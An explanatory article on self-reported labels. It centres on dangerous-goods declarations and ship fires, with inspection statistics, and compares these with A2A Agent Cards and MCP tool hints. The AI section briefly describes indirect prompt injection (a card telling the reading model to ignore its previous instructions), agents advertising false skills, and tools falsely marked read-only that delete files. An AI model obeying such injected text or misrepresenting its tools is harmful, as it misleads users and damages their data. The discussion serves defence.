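# AI agents that rely on self-reported labels from untrusted parties

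## What a self-reported label is and who relies on it

A self-reported label is a statement about an item or a party that comes from someone with a stake in how others treat it. A decision-maker uses the label without observing the fact itself, and usually knows less than the label's author. Examples include a tax return and the list of skills that an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to act for a user) publishes to attract work from other agents. Container shipping has relied on self-reported labels for decades, and records of ship fires and port inspections show how they can be wrong.

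### The path of a declaration

Take one booking: a container, contents "hand tools". The shipper, the company sending the goods, writes those two words and adds a weight. This is the declaration, the self-reported label a shipper gives for cargo: contents, hazard class, weight and handling needs. A freight forwarder, who arranges transport for shippers, copies the description into a booking request, sometimes after combining several customers' goods in one box. The carrier accepts the booking. Had the shipper declared a hazard, the carrier's dangerous-goods staff would have reviewed it first, but "hand tools" goes straight through. The stowage planner, who decides where each box sits on the ship, then works from a list of sizes, weights, destinations and hazard codes. This box has no hazard code. To the planner it is a weight and a port. (In the real case behind the example, the tools turned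 out to be lithium batteries.)

Planners rely on that empty field to decide where to put the box and what to put near it. They keep many hazardous containers away from heat and living quarters, in places a crew can reach, while a box of tools can go deep in a hold. The carriers' safety group CINS advises against loading lithium-ion batteries together with other dangerous goods, according to Marina Civil's *CINS issues latest guidance for shipping lithium-ion cells and batteries in containers*, but nobody can follow that advice if they think the batteries are tools. If a fire starts, an undeclared hazard has no identification number the crew can use to find the right emergency procedure, and no warning placards on the container's sides for responders on shore. *IMO container inspections leave room for improvement*, by the transport insurer TT Club, describes those placards as the key visual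 alert for emergency responders.

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code sets the rules behind those codes and sorts hazardous cargo into nine classes by its main danger. Class 1 is explosives, Class 3 is flammable liquids, and Class 9 is a miscellaneous group that includes lithium batteries. Each entry has a four-digit UN number and a "proper shipping name", and many have a packing group, from I for great danger to III for minor danger. The entry determines the packaging, placards and separation from other cargo. The CINS (2025) guidance covers lithium-ion cells under two numbers, UN 3480 for batteries shipped alone and UN 3481 for batteries inside equipment or packed with it. A cordless drill with its battery is UN 3481, although small batteries can be exempt from most of the code's requirements if their packing meets certain conditions. The shipper classifies the cargo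 and pays the resulting costs.

A shipper who writes "hand tools" instead of declaring lithium batteries avoids extra paperwork, higher charges and the risk of refusal. The container line Ocean Network Express (ONE) requires complete papers 24 hours before the port's cut-off for every shipment with lithium batteries, including those that count as non-dangerous. ONE's *Lithium Battery Notice* lists a safety data sheet and a test report, plus a dangerous-goods declaration and a letter of indemnity where they apply. If a paper is missing at the deadline, ONE moves the booking to a later ship and the customer faces further charges. Carriers also commonly add a surcharge for dangerous goods. ONE refuses used, damaged or waste lithium batteries.

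Normally, nobody later in the chain opens the container to check what is inside. The shipper packs it and seals the doors, and the carrier's bill of lading, the receipt and contract for the cargo, commonly records only what the container is "said to contain". Opening it means breaking the seal, unloading goods that someone else packed, and perhaps missing the ship. A terminal can weigh a closed container, but it can learn little from the weight of a box of tools about what powers them. TT Club estimates that hundreds of thousands of containers move each day. Seven countries reported 77,688 inspections to the International Maritime Organization for all of 2024, fewer than the number of containers that move in a single day. Other countries inspect containers without reporting it, but it would take a great many of them to raise the share inspected substantially.

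Checks do happen, and a few terms are needed to discuss them:

- **Verification** is checking a declaration against evidence its author does not control, such as the sight of the cargo itself.
- A **spot check** is verification of a sample of declarations instead of all of them.
- The **inspection rate** is the share of declarations that someone physically or independently checks.
- **Sensitivity** is the chance that a check finds a false declaration when there is one. An inspector who looks only at the first row of cartons has a low one.
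- **Targeted inspection** is checking the items that a risk score marks as suspicious, as opposed to items drawn at random.

Inspections are meant to check shipping documents, but those documents also influence which containers get inspected. TT Club notes that they are likely to be a key element in that choice, so a bland false description can also lower the chance that anyone looks. Carriers have begun to read the documents more closely. In September 2025 their trade body, the World Shipping Council, started a programme that uses AI to screen cargo before loading, though the screening still starts from what the shipper wrote (MarineLink's *WSC Launches AI Tool for Detecting Misdeclared Goods*, 2025). The cargo-handling association ICHCA says safety begins where someone classifies, packs, describes and declares the goods, well before they reach the terminal gate (Port Technology's *ICHCA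 promotes safe cargo handling documentation*).

### Four ways a label fails

A misdeclaration is a declaration that is false or leaves out something material. It is careless if unintended and deliberate if meant to gain something. When the description of hazardous cargo mentions no hazard, the trade calls the cargo undeclared dangerous goods. The same two words on the same booking could be wrong in four different ways.

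Self-reported labels can be wrong by mistake, without any intent to deceive. A clerk might copy "hand tools" from a sales catalogue without knowing that the battery in the case matters for the label. A former ship vetter writing for Shipfinex, a maritime company's blog, recalls a forwarder who put a trade name where the proper shipping name belonged, and a shipper who chose the wrong packing group.

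A self-reported label could be deliberately false. For example, a shipper who knows that a package contains batteries, and what declaring them would cost, could pick a description that will raise no questions.

A self-reported label can be true but incomplete. "Hand tools" is a true label for a container with nineteen pallets of spanners and one of battery packs, but it omits the batteries. ICHCA's *Managing Lithium-Ion Battery Risks in EV Transport Safety* warns that plain terms such as "household goods" or "tool boxes" can conceal serious hazards. Such omissions are easy in mixed loads, where one heading has to cover many things. Power tools, e-bikes and medical devices often travel in containers with other goods, according to *Hidden cargo risks* (Pecci, 2026).

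A wrong label may also have been true when it was written. For example, a description of tools with mains cables becomes wrong if it is reused for the next year's battery-powered model. A change in the rules can also make a label wrong. In 2025 a shipper could still book an electric car under UN 3171, "battery-powered vehicle". Since 1 January 2026 the IMDG Code has not permitted that entry for vehicles with lithium-ion or sodium-ion batteries (Maersk, 2026), so a form copied from a December 2025 shipment now mislabels an identical car.

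A penalty influences choices, so it directly discourages shippers from lying or deliberately leaving something out of a description. It can't make a clerk correct an error the clerk doesn't know about, but it can give the clerk's employer a reason to pay for training or have someone follow changes in the code, which can indirectly reduce mistakes and outdated labels. Once a firm has taken reasonable care, a larger fine has little further effect, and a clearer form or a better lookup tool will probably help more.

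Careless and deliberate mislabeling can look identical on paper. Britannia P&I's *Misdeclaration of Cargoes in Containers* (2024), a ship insurer's guide, describes a container that caught fire near Long Beach in 2022. The bill of lading listed "synthetic resins", but the container held used lithium-ion batteries. An honest mix-up between two containers would have produced the same bill. A carrier like ONE would have refused the batteries, which suggests a motive for lying but doesn't prove intent.

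### Agent Cards and tool hints

Software agents have begun to use self-reported labels to choose other agents for a task. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025, lets an agent find another agent and delegate work to it. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that gives its name, provider, web address and login requirements, and lists its skills with descriptions and examples. A sample card in the A2A specification advertises a route planner that finds "the optimal driving route" in real-time traffic. A client agent planning a trip reads the card, judges whether the planner suits the task, and sends it the job with any addresses and dates it needs.

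The planner is the client's counterparty, and its interests may differ from those of the agent and its user. As with the container, the client can't look inside it. "Opaque execution" is one of the protocol's guiding principles, which means that agents work together on the basis of declared capabilities and need not reveal their plans, memory or tools. There are sound commercial reasons for this, but it leaves the client with only the declaration to rely on. The protocol also has no fixed vocabulary for skills comparable to the UN numbers. A skill consists of names, tags and examples, so matching a task to an agent usually means asking a language model to interpret the text, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*.

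The A2A protocol requires clients to take very little on trust and gives them little help in deciding what to trust. Its specification requires agents to declare their connection details accurately, makes signatures on cards optional, and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) finds no binding guidance in the specification on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond checking that the file has the right format. The project's sample code comes with a blunter warning that developers should treat everything from an outside agent, including its card, as untrusted input. The public ecosystem is still small. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 deployed cards, though private company networks, which such a scan can't reach, may hold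 many more.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools such as a mailbox or a file store, is in far wider use. Its software kits passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). That figure doesn't count users, and automated systems download the kits repeatedly. An MCP server offers tools, each with a text description that the model reads when choosing among them. The server can also add hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads data, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches the outside world. An application might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only, relying on the tool author's word that it changes nothing.

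The November 2025 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires clients to treat a server's hints about its tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The documentation for one of the official software kits, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, tells clients never to base tool-use decisions on hints from untrusted servers. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that a server can mark a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

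The protocol's designers argued about why the hints should exist. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, saw the value of reliable hints but asked what a client could do with one it had no reason to believe. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call everything a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The argument for keeping hints is that a company running its own servers has good reason to believe its own labels, and that even a doubtful hint can be one input among several. For guarantees, such as ensuring that a tool cannot send data out, Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the tool where it has no access to do harm). It also acknowledges that most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no finer distinctions.

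MCP handles missing labels better than shipping does. A tool with no hints is assumed to be able to change things, destroy data and interact with external systems, although clients vary in how strictly they apply this. A booking with no hazard code is assumed to be harmless. MCP's cautious default removes the advantage of omitting a label, but it doesn't protect against false ones. In both fields, reassuring labels need evidence, while admissions of risk are fairly safe to believe even from a stranger because they disadvantage the person making them. A shipper who declares batteries takes on cost and delay, and a tool author who labels a tool destructive makes a warning box more likely.

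### False facts, hidden instructions and signatures

Much of the security work on agents concerns a different problem, prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a text as if its user had given them. An Agent Card can contain both injected instructions and false self-reported labels. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues call a card that tells the reading model to ignore its previous instructions an "indirect injection", and they classify a card that advertises skills the agent lacks as "skill deception". *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) similarly treats injected prompts separately from false information that reaches an agent through a corrupted source.

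Prompt injection and false labels call for different remedies. Injection succeeds because the model confuses data with commands, so a model that never did so would be immune. That model would still hire the route planner whose card contains false claims about its traffic data, because it would read the card as data and reason correctly from those claims. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would find none in the card. Cargo papers are an example of false labels without injection, because a stowage planner doesn't follow instructions typed into the contents field.

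Signatures don't prevent false labels either. To sign an Agent Card, the provider puts the file into a standard form, so that identical content always gives identical bytes, and signs the result with a private key. The client puts the card into the same form, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the card since it was signed. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a signature can let a client confirm that a card came from the domain it claims. However, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. Signing lets clients detect changes to an honest provider's card by an outsider who lacks the key, but a dishonest provider can register a domain, create a key and validly sign a false card. Ghumare adds that even after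 the check succeeds, the client must decide separately whether to give the work to the organisation behind the key.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for oracles, the components that fetch outside data for blockchain programs. An oracle can prove that a report of rain in New York came from a particular weather site, but not that it is raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. That is fair for a weather service with years of forecasts, but the proxy is much weaker for an agent whose domain is a week old.

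Authenticity is still useful because it shows whom to penalize for a false label. A shipper who has signed "hand tools" can't easily blame the forwarder later. Attestations and warrants build on this. An attestation is a statement by a third party that a claim has passed a check, usually signed so that readers can confirm its origin. Readers then have to trust the third party, who may have looked inside the container or may only have read the form. A warrant is a deposit that a party stakes on a claim and forfeits if someone shows the claim to be false. It gives that party a reason to be accurate only if there is a fair chance that somebody will check.

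## Ship fires traced to cargo declarations

After a ship fire, investigators can sometimes compare the cargo declaration with what is left in the container. They could do this for the Yantian Express and the KMTC Hong Kong, which both caught fire in 2019 after people had made decisions about hazardous cargo without knowing what it was. On the YM Mobility in 2024, a container exploded even though the carrier knew what was in it. The suspected cargo on the Maersk Honam (2018) and the X-Press Pearl (2021) also had a hazard label when it was loaded.

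### Coconut pellets on the Yantian Express

In January 2019, the crew of the Yantian Express found two containers on fire on the forward deck when the ship was a day from Halifax. The deck cargo burned for 19 days. *Fire in the area of the deck cargo* (2020), the report by Germany's marine casualty bureau (BSU), places the start of the fire among containers whose papers mentioned no dangerous goods. One was declared as coconut pellets, a furnace fuel made from ground coconut shell, but investigators found small cubes of coconut charcoal inside, probably meant for water pipes.

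The difference matters because charcoal reacts with oxygen in the air and gives off heat. When some 22 tonnes of it are packed tightly, the middle can grow hotter for weeks and finally ignite. A shipper who declared "charcoal" would normally have had to supply a laboratory test showing that the product heats itself only slightly. The carrier would also have expected a certificate that the maker had let it cool for long enough, and an analysis of its moisture and other contents. The container came with none of these papers. Because the cargo was booked as "coconut pellets", the carrier had no reason to ask for them and took the charcoal on board as ordinary cargo.

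BSU concluded by elimination that the fire probably began in the charcoal. The crew didn't report the charcoal container burning until 11:16 a.m., more than ten hours after they discovered the fire. The first two containers to burn held baby clothes and polypropylene shopping bags, according to the cargo list. The charcoal was beside the bags. It burns at 600 °C or more with hardly any smoke, so a charcoal fire deep in the block could have lit the bags, which ignite at around 400 °C, before anyone noticed. The investigators thought a cigarette dropped during loading, or oil on the cotton, would have started a fire much earlier in the journey. A refrigerated container nearby showed no sign of an internal fire.

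Even so, the bureau wrote that it had "no actual evidence" for the charcoal or for the alternatives. Its process of elimination also depended partly on other labels, because fire had consumed most of the neighbouring cargo and the investigators knew it mainly from the cargo list. They couldn't rule out another false declaration among those containers.

The investigators also could not rule out that the shipper chose the words to avoid the tests, though someone who didn't know the difference between pellets and charcoal could have written the same thing. They emailed the forwarder and the consignee, the company due to receive the goods, but neither replied.

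### The charcoal exemption

Until the end of 2025, the IMDG Code listed charcoal as liable to spontaneous combustion (Class 4.2), but a consignment could travel as ordinary cargo with a laboratory certificate if a sample passed a self-heating test. In the test, a 10 cm cube of charcoal sits in an oven at 140 °C. Under the code's testing manual, if the cube doesn't ignite, a load of 27 cubic metres, roughly what a 20-foot container holds, is presumed not to ignite by itself at 50 °C or below.

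BSU sent some of the Yantian Express charcoal to Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. The institute had too little for the standard test but inferred from smaller samples that the charcoal would pass. It also calculated that 27 cubic metres of the same charcoal could ignite below 50 °C.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. A cube of 27 cubic metres is 3 m wide, 30 times as wide as the test cube, so heat takes about 30² = 900 times as long to escape from its middle. The load is also cooler than the oven, so the reaction is slower. The reaction rate is proportional to e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the activation energy, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. The institute measured an *E* of 67 kJ/mol, which makes the reaction about 230 times slower at 50 °C than at 140 °C. The big cube therefore produces heat about 230 times more slowly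 but loses it about 900 times more slowly, so it is closer to ignition than the small cube in the oven. If *E* were 90 kJ/mol, the reaction would be about 1,500 times slower and the test would be a fair guide. The institute noted that this charcoal differed considerably from what the test assumes.

An honest shipper of the charcoal on the Yantian Express could probably have obtained a certificate and sent it as ordinary cargo, though the carrier would at least have had proof of cooling. The finding has a weakness, because the sample came from a container that had been through the fire and the investigators had no untouched charcoal to compare it with.

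Charcoal that laboratories had certified as exempt caught fire on other voyages. A certificate describes a sample, and the next batch from the same kiln may be fresher, damper or more tightly packed. The length of storage or voyage also matters. BSU compares the case with charcoal fires on the MSC Katrina, after 44 days in a container, and on the Ludwigshafen Express, after 35 days at sea.

Other shippers avoided the word "charcoal". "Tablets for water pipe" is a fair description to a customer and, unlike "coconut pellets", isn't false. But it doesn't alert a booking clerk to the fire risk, and a search of bookings for "charcoal" won't find it. A carrier can add such names to its search terms, as the AI screening systems now in use try to do, but sellers can always think of new ones.

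Since 1 January 2026, shippers have had to declare all charcoal as dangerous goods, and a passed test no longer exempts it. The general remedy is to remove exemptions that rest on a party's own evidence. Such an exemption makes sense only if the certificate behind it is reliable enough for what is at stake. Suppose that handling a load as dangerous costs an extra $500 and a ship fire costs $100 million. The exemption then saves money only if fewer than one exempt load in 200,000 starts a fire that dangerous-goods handling would have prevented, and testing a few cubes of charcoal can't establish a rate that low.

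The new rule also lets a clerk spot a problem without having to judge a certificate, because "charcoal" listed with no hazard class must be wrong. But it burdens shippers whose charcoal would never have burned. It does little about a shipper who writes "coconut pellets", and may even make lying more tempting, because declaring charcoal honestly now costs more. The rule works best against carelessness and sincere reliance on a poor test.

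Developers of AI agents could treat tools the same way. If an agent must ask its user before running any tool that can access a mailbox, the tool's author can't remove that step by adding a read-only hint.

### Undeclared chemicals on the KMTC Hong Kong

When the KMTC Hong Kong caught fire at the Thai port of Laem Chabang on 25 May 2019, port officials told firefighters and residents that the containers held "dolls and toys" and no chemicals, according to Bangkok Post's *Port fire sparks scrutiny*. In fact, 13 containers held 325 tonnes of calcium hypochlorite, a water-treatment chemical that releases chlorine as it burns. At least 228 people went to hospital with burns, eye irritation and breathing difficulties, and the port's chief put the total victims at 1,225.

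The emergency response in this case depended on a label that was missing. The Nation's *Toxic chemicals caused seaport fire* (2019) quotes the environmental expert Somnuck Jongmeewasin, who said that firefighters, residents and medical staff did not know what they were dealing with, and that officers at the site lacked proper protection as a result. He also criticised the use of water, but this complaint is weaker than the one about protection, because large amounts of water are commonly used on burning oxidisers (substances that feed a fire with oxygen) such as calcium hypochlorite.

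Inspectors found the chemicals in the containers, so the contents are better established than the cause of the fire. A day after the fire, the port authority said the "most plausible cause" was the calcium hypochlorite together with chlorinated paraffin wax from five other containers. By the end of the week, Deputy Transport Minister Pailin Chuchottaworn had told reporters that calcium hypochlorite caused the explosion.

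Accounts differ on who left the hazard out. A representative of the shipping line told Bangkok Post that the containers "were not declared at the load port" and that the line would seek compensation from the cargo's owners. But the minister said in The Nation's *Investigators find 325 tonnes of hazardous chemicals onboard cargo ship* (2019) that they had been "declared at the origin and destination, but not during the route". If the line was right, the shippers hid the cargo from everyone, and a penalty on shippers would address the problem. That penalty wouldn't help if, as the minister's account implies, somebody had the correct label and didn't pass it to a port where the containers were only in transit. In that case the port needs to receive the full cargo list, which Laem Chabang began requiring from every ship after the fire.

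Shippers had a motive to lie. Bangkok Post cites an estimate that hazardous goods cost three times as much to ship as other goods. FreightWaves' *Toxic chemicals likely caused KMTC Hong Kong fire* reports that Maersk had refused to carry calcium hypochlorite since 2015. But Bangkok Post says only that "some believe" there was deliberate concealment.

### A true label on the YM Mobility

On 9 August 2024 a refrigerated container exploded on the deck of the YM Mobility in the Chinese port of Ningbo. It held 16 tonnes of tert-butyl perbenzoate, an organic peroxide used in making plastics. The Chinese authorities' *Investigation report on the fire and explosion accident of the "M" ship* found that the declarations were in order, the cans had the right labels, and the container displayed the right hazard placards on all four sides. These findings don't support the claim in some trade reports that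 the cargo was misdeclared.

The problem was that nobody had plugged in the refrigerated container. The IMDG Code doesn't require temperature control for this peroxide at sea. The Maritime Executive's *Massive Container Explosion Was Caused By Self-Heating Chemical Cargo* (2025) explains that the destination terminal in Jebel Ali did require refrigerated storage. The forwarder couldn't book a powered slot on the ship, so it agreed with its customer to use a refrigerated container as an ordinary box and plug it in on arrival. The carrier accepted the plan.

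An unplugged refrigerated container is a well-insulated, nearly airtight box. Workers packed this one at about 35 °C on 25 July, and it then stood in open yards through a heatwave. The peroxide breaks down slowly even at room temperature, releasing heat. The trapped heat warmed the cargo, which then broke down faster. A sailor noticed a strange smell at about 13:30, and the container exploded 16 minutes later. The crew got ashore unharmed.

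The investigators could compare this cargo with another 1.6 tonnes of peroxide from the same batch, which left the factory on the same truck but travelled in an ordinary container. It waited in the same yards and reached Malaysia safely. It was only a tenth of the quantity, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it fits the explanation that the insulated container was the problem. The investigators were confident about the cause and held both the carrier and the shipper responsible.

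Checking the declaration would not have prevented this explosion, because the container held exactly what the papers described. The carrier knew the cargo, the type of container and the lack of power, and anyone could look up the weather, but no one properly assessed how those facts would combine. The official recommendations therefore concern how carriers and shippers review transport plans for organic peroxides.

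### Declared cargo on the Maersk Honam and the X-Press Pearl

A fire that began in a hold of the Maersk Honam in March 2018 killed five of its 27 crew. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau (TSIB) could not conclusively establish the cause, according to its report *Fire on board Maersk Honam at Arabian Sea on 6 March 2018* (2020). It suspected 54 containers of sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a swimming-pool disinfectant, because the first smoke smelled of chlorine. The shippers had declared the disinfectant under Class 9, the miscellaneous group, as a substance harmful to aquatic life, which a special provision of the IMDG Code allowed.

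The label was correct under the rules, but it didn't show the carrier that the chemical can break down and heat itself. The planners put all 54 containers in one block below deck, where the main firefighting system was carbon dioxide. In most of their safety data sheets, the makers described the product as an oxidiser and advised flooding it with water instead. Those sheets were mostly scanned pages that software couldn't search, and carriers didn't have to collect them at booking.

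As with the charcoal, small-scale tests were a poor guide to a large load. The data sheets typically gave decomposition temperatures of 230 to 252 °C, but a fire expert hired by the ship's operator thought a mass as large as the roughly 1,000 tonnes on board might start to decompose at ordinary hold temperatures. TSIB recommended that Singapore seek a review of the special provision, aiming to move the chemical to Class 5.1 (oxidisers).

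The investigators ruled out misdeclaration, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The fire expert found no sign of it in the wreckage, but the fire had destroyed most of the evidence. Maersk later opened random containers from the same shippers and found nothing wrong, which suggests that those shippers usually declared their cargo correctly but doesn't show what was in the containers that burned.

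The X-Press Pearl caught fire off Colombo in May 2021 and became a total loss. TSIB's *Fire onboard X-Press Pearl at Colombo Anchorage on 20 May 2021* (2023) found no conclusive cause but gives a leaking container of nitric acid as the likely origin. The declaration correctly named the acid and its main hazard class but omitted the concentration and packing group, and the cargo manifest gave the spill instructions for a weaker acid. The instructions for the actual strength warn that the acid may ignite combustible material, and the crew treated the leak with sawdust. The investigators couldn't tell whether the sawdust contributed to the fire. The crew also hadn't checked the details of the cargo, so more accurate paperwork might have made no difference.

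The packing was a more serious problem. The acid was in plastic tanks inside metal cages, and the IMDG Code permits such tanks for acid this strong for only two years after manufacture. Neither the shipper nor the ship's operator knew how old the tanks were. The shipper had signed a statement that the packing met the rules, relying on the word of the exporter who packed the container. The signature only passed on the exporter's claim, though the operator could have taken it as confirmation from a second party.

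Better evidence was available before loading. On 3 May, a week before the container went on board, a second one from the same exporter was leaking at the port of Jebel Ali. The terminal told the shipper, but the shipper didn't tell the ship's operator, who learned of that leak only after the fire had started. By then two ports had declined to unload the container leaking on board. TSIB suggests that packers photograph the tanks and send the pictures to the operator with certificates of the manufacturing date. This evidence would still come from the exporter, but it is harder to provide carelessly than a signature.

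### What fire investigations leave out

A fire often destroys the evidence that would show whether a label was true, so investigators have to reason from what survives. If they find that a container was falsely labelled, they may suspect its cargo wrongly. BSU listed the declared contents of 32 containers in the part of the deck where the Yantian Express fire began. If one container in a hundred had a false description, a group of 32 would include at least one such container about 27% of the time, with or without a fire. Finding a false label near a fire therefore does not show that the mislabelled cargo started it, although self-heating charcoal is a much more likely cause than mislabelled furniture would be.

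These investigations also provide little evidence of intent, so they can't show what share of false labels is deliberate rather than careless. The German and Singaporean bureaus work to prevent accidents and do not assign blame, and the people who could explain a false declaration have good reason to stay silent.

Investigators also study mainly disasters. They write no casualty report when a container of undeclared charcoal arrives without burning, or when a correct declaration leads a planner to put a container somewhere safe. The five fires can show how a label contributed to a fire, but they can't be used to estimate how often cargo is misdeclared or how often misdeclared containers catch fire. Estimating the misdeclaration rate requires opening containers that haven't burned.

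## What container inspections find

After the Maersk Honam fire, Maersk asked the National Cargo Bureau, an American non-profit that inspects cargo, to open 100 containers arriving at US ports. The bureau offered the same inspections to other large carriers and inspected 500 containers in all, free of charge. The results are probably the best public evidence on how often dangerous-goods declarations are false. Governments open far more containers every year, but their headline figures combine false papers with loose cargo and missing placards.

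### The 500 containers

The National Cargo Bureau normally inspects dangerous goods leaving the United States. To reach containers that usually escape inspection, it included imports, general cargo, and exports from shippers whose containers it had not inspected before. According to its *Container Inspection Safety Initiative*, 274 of the 500 containers it inspected failed, or 55%. That rate is a poor guide to false declarations, because the most common fault was badly secured cargo, which inspectors found in 217 containers.

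The misdeclaration rate is based on the 263 containers whose shippers had declared dangerous goods. Of these, 17 (6.5%) failed on documents or misdeclaration (12 of 158 imports and 5 of 105 exports). National Cargo Bureau's white paper, *A comprehensive holistic approach to enhance safety* (2022), gives the same percentage and denominator. Its later announcement, *NCB Container Inspection Safety Initiative* (2023), is worded less carefully, as if 6.5% of all the inspected containers held misdeclared dangerous goods. That would be 32 or 33 containers, about twice as many as the inspectors found.

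Luck has a large effect on a count as small as 17. The standard error for a share *p* found in *n* inspections is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.065 × 0.935/263), or about 1.5 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 3.5% to 9.5%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a 95% interval of 4% to 10%. The difference between imports (7.6%) and exports (4.8%) could easily be due to chance.

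The 17 failures include trivial errors as well as serious ones. Maritime Professional's *Containership Fires* (2019) describes documentation errors ranging from simple slips to wrong categories and quantities, any of which could make a container fail inspection. The bureau's president, Ian Lennard, acknowledged in FreightWaves' *Container inspections reveal misdeclared cargo, poor stowage* that some of the misdeclarations posed no safety problem. The white paper puts serious risks from misdeclared cargo at 2.5% of dangerous-goods imports, or 4 of 158 containers. It suggests applying that rate to the 5.4 million dangerous-goods containers shipped each year, which gives 135,000. Because the rate is based on only four cases, however, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%, or from some 54,000 containers to more than 300,000.

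These figures don't separate careless errors from deliberate ones. The white paper attributes them to both, and argues that bans encourage false declarations. When carriers refuse calcium hypochlorite, the chemical in the KMTC Hong Kong fire, some shippers declare it as "calcium chloride" or "chloride of lime". Calcium chloride is a much safer salt, but "chloride of lime" is an old name for a bleach that contains calcium hypochlorite, so an honest shipper might use it. The white paper also reports that one major carrier's keyword search flagged many more suspicious bookings in 2015, and partly attributes the rise to ports tightening their rules after the Tianjin warehouse explosion that August. That timing suggests a motive to lie, although a flagged booking isn't proof of a false declaration.

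Errors can also enter the papers after the shipper has finished with them. In 71% of 3,286 reviews aboard container ships over three years, the bureau found discrepancies in the dangerous-cargo manifest, such as a wrong shipping name or a missing signature. That rate is per ship, so individual entries can be wrong far less often. If each manifest listed 300 containers, an error rate of one entry in 250 would be enough to put at least one mistake on 70% of ships.

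### Who chose the containers, and how far inspectors looked

The interval of 4% to 10% accounts for chance but assumes a random sample, and the 500 containers were not chosen at random. Lennard told FreightWaves that each of the four participating companies had its own method of targeting containers. Before the inspections began, American Shipper's *National Cargo Bureau will inspect containers* (2018) reported that Maersk would pick its own containers and that the project would concentrate on countries with few inspections. The mix of countries greatly affects the results. Of the 45 dangerous-goods containers from India, 39 failed on at least one ground, compared with 34 of 68 from the rest of Asia.

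In January 2019 Maersk announced that the bureau would inspect containers at four US ports, and both van Marle (2019) and AJOT's *Maersk Physical Container Inspection Pilot* report that the containers would be chosen at random. But Maersk was paying for those inspections, at least initially, while the bureau did the 500 for free, so the Maersk inspections may have been a separate project. If the carriers chose containers they already suspected for the 500, 6.5% is too high for their dangerous-goods traffic as a whole.

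The inspection method, by contrast, probably makes the figure too low. Inspectors did "tailgate" inspections, opening the doors and looking in without unloading everything. The U.S. Coast Guard's *National Container Inspection Program* (2019) defines a tailgate inspection, for its own inspectors, as reaching no further than the first three feet, less than a tenth of the length of a 40-foot container. If inspectors never mistake a true declaration for a false one, the real rate of false declarations is the rate found divided by the share of false declarations that inspectors catch. If they catch half, a finding of 6.5% would mean that 13% of the declarations were false.

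Low sensitivity matters most for undeclared dangerous goods. The bureau failed 125 of the 237 containers that shippers had declared as ordinary cargo, and FreightWaves reports that those failures involved badly secured loads. Lennard compared finding hidden hazards in general cargo to "finding a needle in a haystack". Even if inspectors found none in 237 containers, some could have been there. If a share *x* of such containers hides a hazard and inspectors spot every one, the chance of finding none is (1 − *x*)^237, which falls below 5% once *x* passes 1.3%. If inspectors spot only one in four, that threshold rises to 5%, so finding none would be compatible with as many as one in twenty of these containers hiding a hazard.

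The bureau started a second round in September 2023 but does not appear to have published any results. It invited shippers and forwarders to volunteer and allowed remote inspections. Careful firms may be more likely to volunteer, so a rate below 6.5% wouldn't show that declarations had improved.

### Two failure rates for US exports

Of the 105 dangerous-goods exports in the initiative, 40 (38%) failed. In a year of the bureau's ordinary US inspections, 2,569 of 32,387 dangerous-goods containers (7.9%) failed. At the ordinary rate, only about eight of the 105 would have failed, so chance can't explain the gap.

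The National Cargo Bureau sees a possible sign that shippers follow the rules when they face a reasonable chance of inspection. According to Lennard in FreightWaves, a shipper who fails may have to redo the papers, retrieve the container from the terminal and repack it, and so learns to get it right after one or two failures. That could reduce both kinds of error, because failing costs money for shippers who cut corners and teaches those who didn't know how to secure a load.

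However, the two groups of containers may have differed in other ways. The carriers may have picked containers that looked suspicious. The exporters were new to inspection and could have been smaller or less experienced firms, which would fail more often even if inspections changed nobody's behaviour. Inspectors on a project meant to uncover hidden dangers may have been stricter than usual. Advance notice could matter too, because a shipper who knows an inspector is coming can fix the load first. The white paper doesn't report how much notice shippers had in either programme.

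The initiative's results for general cargo give the bureau's explanation some support. The bureau routinely inspects dangerous goods, and American exporters did better than foreign ones only with that kind of cargo. Their general cargo failed 58% of the time, slightly more often than imported general cargo at 51%. But shippers of dangerous goods are also supposed to have special training, which could produce the same pattern.

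Figures from Rotterdam are harder to reconcile with it. A small firm there inspected about 15% of its clients' outbound hazardous containers in a year and still rejected 23% for poor securing, according to American Shipper. Either a 15% inspection rate doesn't change much, or the firm's inspectors are stricter than the bureau's, in which case failure rates from different inspectors aren't comparable.

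The gap between 38% and 7.9% also mainly reflects packing faults. Only five of the 105 exports failed on documents or misdeclaration, and the bureau doesn't break down the 7.9% by type of fault. The prospect of inspection may well reduce loose cargo, which anyone who opens the doors can see, but have much less effect on batteries packed behind a row of spanners. The bureau also has a financial stake in the answer because it sells inspections. It would have had to assign inspections to shippers at random to separate the explanations.

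### Government inspections

In 2024, inspectors in seven countries found faults in 8,850 of 77,688 containers (11.39%). The World Shipping Council, which took over compiling the results when the International Maritime Organization stopped, has since submitted the 2025 figures. Schuler (2026), in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*, reports that inspectors found faults in 9,645 of 93,079 containers that year (10.36%).

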